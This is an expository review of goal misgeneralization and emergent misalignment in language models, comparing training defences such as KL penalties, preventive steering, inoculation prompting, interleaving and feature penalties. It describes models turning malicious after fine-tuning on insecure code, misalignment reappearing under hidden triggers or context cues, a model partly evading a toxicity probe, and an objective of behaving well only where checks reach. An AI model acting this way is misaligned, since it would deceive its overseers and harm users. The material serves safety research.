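A long run without mistakes is also weak evidence that the agent has found the right reward. If the agent keeps getting the same task, it can copy the first demonstration each time and learn nothing more. Some objectives stay tied even if the agent can set any bonus it likes but can't change the environment. When the coin is always at the end of the level, every route that reaches one reaches the other, so no bonus can reveal whether the person values the coin or the end of the level.

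A person who knows that the agent is learning can help by choosing what to demonstrate. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that it can be worth accepting less reward on an action to convey more information. In its example, a demonstrator who heads straight for the most valuable place shows the robot little beyond where that place is, while one who also visits other valuable places gives it a better estimate of the reward. The post room colleague could do the same by deliberately putting an invoice in a white envelope.

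### Describing the task in words

"Collect the coin" and "run to the end of the level" describe different goals, even in levels where they earn the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* summarises work by Starace (2023), who investigated whether describing an agent's task in ordinary language could bias it towards the intended goal.

A description can break the tie only if the agent connects the words with the right things. An agent that hears "collect the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the end could learn that the phrase means running to the right. The phrase would then fit both goals, just as the other features do. Pretraining on text may help, because people write about coins in many contexts besides the ends of levels. But knowing what an instruction means doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it, and Gopher asked its redundant questions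 despite an instruction in its prompt.

A more recent proposal applies descriptions to language models that act as agents. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) argue that models often break the rules of safe behaviour outside the training distribution because training on human preferences leaves those rules implicit. They propose learning the constraints as explicit statements in natural language. A person can read such a statement and notice that it is wrong, which is hard to do with a table of weights, but the wording may still be ambiguous in the cases nobody thought of.

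### Asking for help after training

If objectives are still tied at deployment, a system could stop and ask for help when it meets a case that separates them. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on the usual levels and a second on levels with the coin in random places. The second agent chose the next action whenever the first asked for help.

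Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They measured this uncertainty in five ways, and with each one the agent collected more coins than when it never asked. But it asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. The agent did better when it used an anomaly detector, which flagged scenes unlike those in training, to decide when to ask. Asking at random moments worked about as well as using the detector and clearly better than asking when unsure. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early, before the agent could make a mistake.

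To find out what was going wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. This wouldn't be possible in a real deployment, but it shows how much better the timing could be. Both controllers far outperformed every other method. The controller given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the first agent's internal representation of the scene, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation leaves out the coin.

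This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that seeing the coin did not discernibly change their agent's estimates of future reward. An agent that has learned to run right can be quite certain about its next action, because its calculations don't include the designers' uncertainty about its goal. Disagreement about the coin among several candidates trained to differ, as in DivDis, might reveal the ambiguity, but only if their shared network still represented the coin.

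### Hedging between the possibilities

A system can sometimes act well without finding out which possibility is true. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

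Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose to judge a policy by its average return over all the environments that fit the training data, weighted by how probable each one is:

J(π) = Σ P(M | data) J_M(π)

Here M is a possible environment and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in it.

Their experiment used photographs of clothing. An agent guessed the type of garment, lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. With standard training, it repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely on new photographs, because it had never needed a second guess in training. Another version, which tried the labels from most to least likely, tied with it in training but did much better on new photographs. Ghosh and colleagues also report significant gains on several games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun, using an ensemble of policies to approximate the weighted average.

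These examples concern uncertainty about how to reach an agreed goal. Hedging between goals works only if one course of action can serve both. Suppose that reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were equally likely to be the intended goal, that the intended goal was worth 10 points, and that touching the coin did not end the level. If fetching the coin on the way to the end lost the agent 1 point, the detour would earn 9 points, while running straight to the end would earn 5 on average. In the real game, touching the coin ends the level, so no policy can average more than 5. Asking the designers is then worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 5 points.

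If the agent gave one goal a probability of 99.9%, it should ask only if asking would lose it less than 0.01 points. By this calculation, an agent confident in the wrong goal should carry on without asking. Training can't correct the odds between tied goals, so the designers have to supply reasonable ones.

### When nobody can supply the answer

Minimax-regret training needs levels that distinguish the goals and a correct reward in those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that either may be missing. If the goals agree in every level available before deployment, the paper suggests that designers may need a different approach, such as asking for help.

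Asking people can work when they could judge the new situation but could not produce it in advance. However, the system has to recognise the situation before it acts, and Trinh and colleagues' agent usually asked too late. In CoinRun, an agent that fails to get the coin misses out on 10 points and starts a new level, whereas a system that transfers money or operates machinery may not get a second attempt.

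Developers can also face the opposite difficulty, where they can produce the situation but can't judge it, as with the code whose faults the engineer misses. Amin and colleagues say that a policy's shortfall arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if a person doesn't notice it. That is reasonable for a matter of taste, but not for a fault that crashes the program a year later.

Developers can sometimes know the right label without being able to work it out from the code. For example, they could insert a fault into correct code and record it. The label is then certain even if an engineer reviewing the code would miss the fault. But this covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to insert, and a system might learn to report only those kinds.

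A person can also judge a candidate's reasons instead of its answers. Lee and colleagues produced heat maps of the parts of an image that each head relied on. For the images of digits and vehicles, the heat maps for a single training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person could choose between them without labelling any target data. A picture that separates "whether this code is correct" from "whether the engineer would think so" would be much harder to find.

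The worst case combines both difficulties. The objective "do the task properly wherever the developers can check the result, and otherwise do something else" agrees with the intended objective on every case that the developers can both produce and judge, so no number of questions about such cases can separate the two. The developers could use the system only for work they can check, where both objectives lead to the same behaviour, but they would lose its help with everything else.

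## Penalties that carry information about the intended behaviour

Designers who can't supply the right answer in every case may still know something about the behaviour they want, and a penalty can carry that knowledge. In the post room model, the training data require w₁ + w₂ = 1, and weight decay picks the pair closest to (0, 0). Suppose the post room has an older model that it trusts, with weights (r₁, r₂), and penalises distance from those weights instead:

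Ω = ½[(w₁ − r₁)² + (w₂ − r₂)²]

With a small λ, training changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. If the older model has weights (0.1, 0.7), the new one ends at (0.2, 0.8) and gives Monday's invoice in its white envelope a score of 0.8. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so the older model determines the difference between them. Weight decay is the special case where the reference model gives every letter a score of zero.

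People can also say directly which features should count. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used expert annotation to choose which of a network's input gradients to penalise. An input gradient measures how much the output changes when one part of the input changes. In the post room model, the gradient for envelope colour is w₁. If the colleague marks colour as irrelevant, the penalty is w₁², and the only pair with zero loss and zero penalty is (0, 1), the invoice rule. If the colleague wanted the envelope rule, they would mark the contents as irrelevant instead. Ross and colleagues report that their models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

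Marking inputs is impractical for a language model, because no particular word makes advice malicious. More recent methods get their information elsewhere:

| Source of information | What training discourages | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay) | Large weights | Nothing about the intended behaviour |
| Marks on features | Sensitivity to the marked features | A judgement about which features matter |
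| Reference model | Departures from that model | A model that already behaves well |
| Direction in the network's activity | Greater use of a concept | Examples with and without the concept |
| Instruction | Learning a trait as a default | A description of the unwanted trait |
| Added examples | Solutions that fit those examples badly | Examples of good behaviour |

### Five defences against emergent misalignment

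Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared methods of these kinds. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its language models. The company wants a model to learn from a customer's data without becoming malicious on other subjects, but Soligo and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning favours the general solution. The five methods work as follows:

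- A KL penalty adds λD_KL(θ, θ₀) to the loss, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model θ and the original model θ₀ on the fine-tuning examples.
- LDIFS, an older method for preventing forgetting, adds λ‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖². Here x lists the network's internal activity at every fifth layer.
- Preventive steering uses a persona vector e, the model's average internal activity when it answers under an "evil" instruction minus its average under a "helpful" one. During training, the method replaces the activity h at one layer with h + αe. The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction.
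- Inoculation prompting replaces the model's standing instruction during training with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." In use, the model gets its ordinary instruction back.
- Interleaving mixes harmless examples from a general dataset into the customer's data.

The customer's data were 6,000 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Kaczér and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset for testing and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on the rest. They then asked the tuned model eight general questions, each in three formats, and 30 held-out questions from the customer's field. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score above 50, and as incoherent if its coherence score was below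 50.

These are averages over the four datasets, with interleaved examples equal to 5% of the customer's data:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the customer's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
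| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

High figures in the last column count as success, although no company would want a model that gives bad legal advice. They show that the defence did not stop the model from learning the behaviour in its training data.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the defences interfere with harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic with redefined symbols, so that + might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with redefined symbols, and most of the defences did about as well. With the KL penalty, accuracy was at most 1%. Training with the penalty still raised accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, from 41.6% to 44.6%,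 while training with preventive steering raised it to 48.8%.

Preventive steering did badly in reinforcement learning. A smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training, but fell to 38% with the strongest steering. The model learns from its own answers in this setting, and the steering vector presumably made those answers worse. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did no harm here, and accuracy still reached 88% with the KL penalty.

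Most of these scores come from single runs, and two runs of the same KL setting on legal advice gave 2.2% and 3.0% misaligned answers. The results also depend on model size. With 32 billion parameters, inoculation prompting reduced general misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, the same as interleaving with selected examples, though it also reduced learning in the customer's field. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which misalignment scores for identical answers shifted substantially with the judge and the threshold, but when Kaczér and colleagues rescored a subset with a stronger judge, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

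### Why selected examples did best overall

Interleaving with selected examples was the only method that greatly reduced general misalignment on the smaller model without making it less coherent or impeding any of the learning. To select the examples, Kaczér and colleagues first trained some models to be misaligned. For every example in the general dataset, they then calculated

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

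L_al is the original model's average loss per word or word fragment on the example's answer, and L_mis is the same quantity averaged over the misaligned models. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so s is large when the answer is much less probable under the misaligned models than under the original. The constant ε keeps answers with an unusually small L_al from dominating the ranking.

A malicious model and a helpful one might explain how to boil pasta in the same words, so that example would do little to separate them. An example with a large gap between the two models does distinguish them, and it comes with the right answer.

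The number of added examples needed depends on how much higher the general solution's loss is on them than the narrow one's. Suppose the general solution has a loss of 0.11 on the customer's data and the narrow one has a loss of 0.19. With 5 added examples per 100 of the customer's, the general solution loses its advantage if its loss on the added examples is higher by an average of more than 100 × 0.08 / 5 = 1.6. If the average gap is only 0.4, more than 20 added examples per 100 are needed.

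Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals of harmful requests, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning. When they added examples equal to 50% of the customer's data, 26.4% of general answers were incoherent with random examples and 13.4% with selected ones.

Selection may have preserved coherence partly because dividing by L_al favours answers that the original model was already likely to give. The figure was 13.3% when the original model wrote its own answers to randomly chosen prompts, without selection.

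Kaczér and colleagues never used misaligned models trained on the dataset under test. When testing on insecure code, for example, they used models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. They therefore had to anticipate emergent misalignment, but not the field it would come from.

### A penalty on the training data that changes behaviour elsewhere

Soligo and colleagues computed their KL penalty on other subjects, where the narrow and general solutions behave differently, while Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the fine-tuning examples. If the two solutions gave identical probabilities on those examples, the penalty would be the same for both and would not favour either. Yet Kaczér and colleagues' penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by more than 90%.

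One likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for all subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts and on general questions had moderate to high overlap in direction. Limiting the change on one set of prompts would then also limit it on the other.

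Research on forgetting supports this explanation. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets about other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, meaning that KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variance in forgetting.

The penalty also contains information that the training loss lacks. The loss depends only on the probability of the word in the training answer, whereas KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all the words. Suppose the original model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is the training answer. The distributions (0.20, 0.10, 0.70) and (0.01, 0.29, 0.70) have the same training loss, but their divergences from the original are about 1.03 and 1.31. The penalty therefore favours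 the first, which keeps the original 2:1 ratio between the other two words. Solutions with the same training loss can differ in their penalty, but the one with the smaller penalty is not guaranteed to be the narrow one.

The results at different strengths show both selective and indiscriminate effects. They are again averages over the four datasets:

| Strength λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the customer's field |
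|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 4.5% |

At 0.03, general misalignment is down by 43% but misalignment in the customer's field by only 4%. This looks as if the penalty favours the narrow solution, but it could also be a weakened general solution that still crosses the judge's threshold in the customer's field but less often elsewhere. Scaling up the fine-tuned weights, as Soligo and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

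At 0.3, the model has learned little of either behaviour. The failure on redefined arithmetic symbols also suggests that a strong penalty mainly limits learning, since that task does not involve malice.

### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they instead included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish without capitals. The same data can therefore produce opposite results under different instructions, because the instruction supplies information the data lack about which habit is intended.

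Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. If a model gives Spanish a probability of 0.001 without the instruction, learning to use Spanish can lower the loss by up to 6.9. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.99, the loss can fall by only another 0.01.

The instruction has to describe or at least evoke the trait. One prompt closely resembled a successful one but did not mention errors in code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly.

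This may be why inoculation helped Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model so little. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to make a model misbehave, perhaps because the model rejects harmful requests. A prompt can also be too strong. In a small experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, a model could end up with less of a trait than it had before training if the prompt elicited more of the trait than the training answers contained.

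### Using the network's internal activity

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and others proposed in 2025, removes a concept from the network's internal activity during training. If h is the activity at some layer and d is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the network continues with

h − (h · d)d

Training then has to lower the loss without using that direction. In the post room, removing the colour signal would leave only w₂v, so the model would have to learn the invoice rule.

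Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, search for the relevant directions automatically. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the activity at a layer into tens of thousands of features. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model until it becomes misaligned, then find the features whose activity differs most from the original model's on 44 test prompts.
2. Strengthen each of these features in the original model to see whether it starts to misbehave, and reverse the change in the misaligned model to see whether it stops.
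3. Keep the 20 features with the most reliable effects.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty on any change in these features towards misalignment.

For a feature that becomes more active in the misaligned model, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its activity in the model under training and z₀ its activity in the original. The penalty is zero if the feature becomes less active, and the formula is reversed for features that misalignment weakens. Unlike a KL penalty, it leaves the model free to change in other ways.

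Training on bad financial advice led to misaligned answers on 40% of general prompts without the penalty, 21% at a moderate strength and 2.8% at a very high strength, where 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of harmful data. At one setting, it reduced general misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields, but reduced the model's tendency to give the bad advice it was trained on by only about 4%. Penalising random features had no such effect. The method outperformed a KL penalty, inoculation prompting and preventive steering, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with interleaving.

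When training continued for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The penalty had discouraged one way of reaching the general solution, but the data still favoured that solution, and longer training reached it another way.

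A penalty can also be based on a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's internal activity. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a penalty based on a toxicity probe modestly reduced the toxicity that a model learned from toxic data, but did no better than simpler methods. The model also partly evaded the probe. Training based on preferences between answers kept toxicity detectable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests probes that keep updating as the model changes.

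### When the information is wrong or incomplete

A reference model passes on its mistakes. If the post room's older model had weights (0.7, 0.1) because it had learned to sort by colour, the new model would end at (0.8, 0.2) and send white-enveloped invoices to the wrong tray. If a chat model already tends to tell users what they want to hear, a penalty for departing from it makes that habit harder to remove. Choosing examples by the perplexity gap doesn't solve this, because an aligned model and a misaligned one that share a flaw will show no gap on the examples that would correct that flaw.

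A concept direction can be a proxy too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract a persona vector from only a verbal description of a trait, such as malice. The vector reflects whatever differs between the answers that show the trait and those that don't, which may include tone or length as well as the trait itself. Similarly, if developers fit a direction for "this code is correct" to an engineer's verdicts, it might only represent what the engineer would call correct. This is the same tie as in Friedl and colleagues' example.

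The direction may also be unavailable or unstable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract directions for some traits, although researchers could recover such a direction by transferring it from a related fine-tuned model. *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment is limited.

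Extra information can also rule out one bad solution while leaving another. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless recipes and fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

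They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The models trained on this mix gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when asked to format its answers as Python strings, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The harmless examples had ruled out "be malicious everywhere" but not "be malicious when the context resembles the harmful data". Kaczér and colleagues' interleaving adds information in the same way, so low misalignment scores on general questions don't show that it removed the context-dependent solution.

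Misalignment can also return after inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the inoculation prompt could bring it back, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word to mark the unwanted behaviour, found that negating the marked instruction often still elicited that behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts recover more of the behaviour when they produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that less misalignment returned when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but some remained.

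Designers don't always need to know the exact confusion in advance. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that appeared only when the user's message contained a secret trigger. One inoculation prompt described an assistant that was malicious only when the message contained "an unusual token". It did not identify the trigger, but it largely protected the model. Prompts that mentioned malice or unusual behaviour but no trigger were much less effective, so the designers still had to suspect that a trigger existed.
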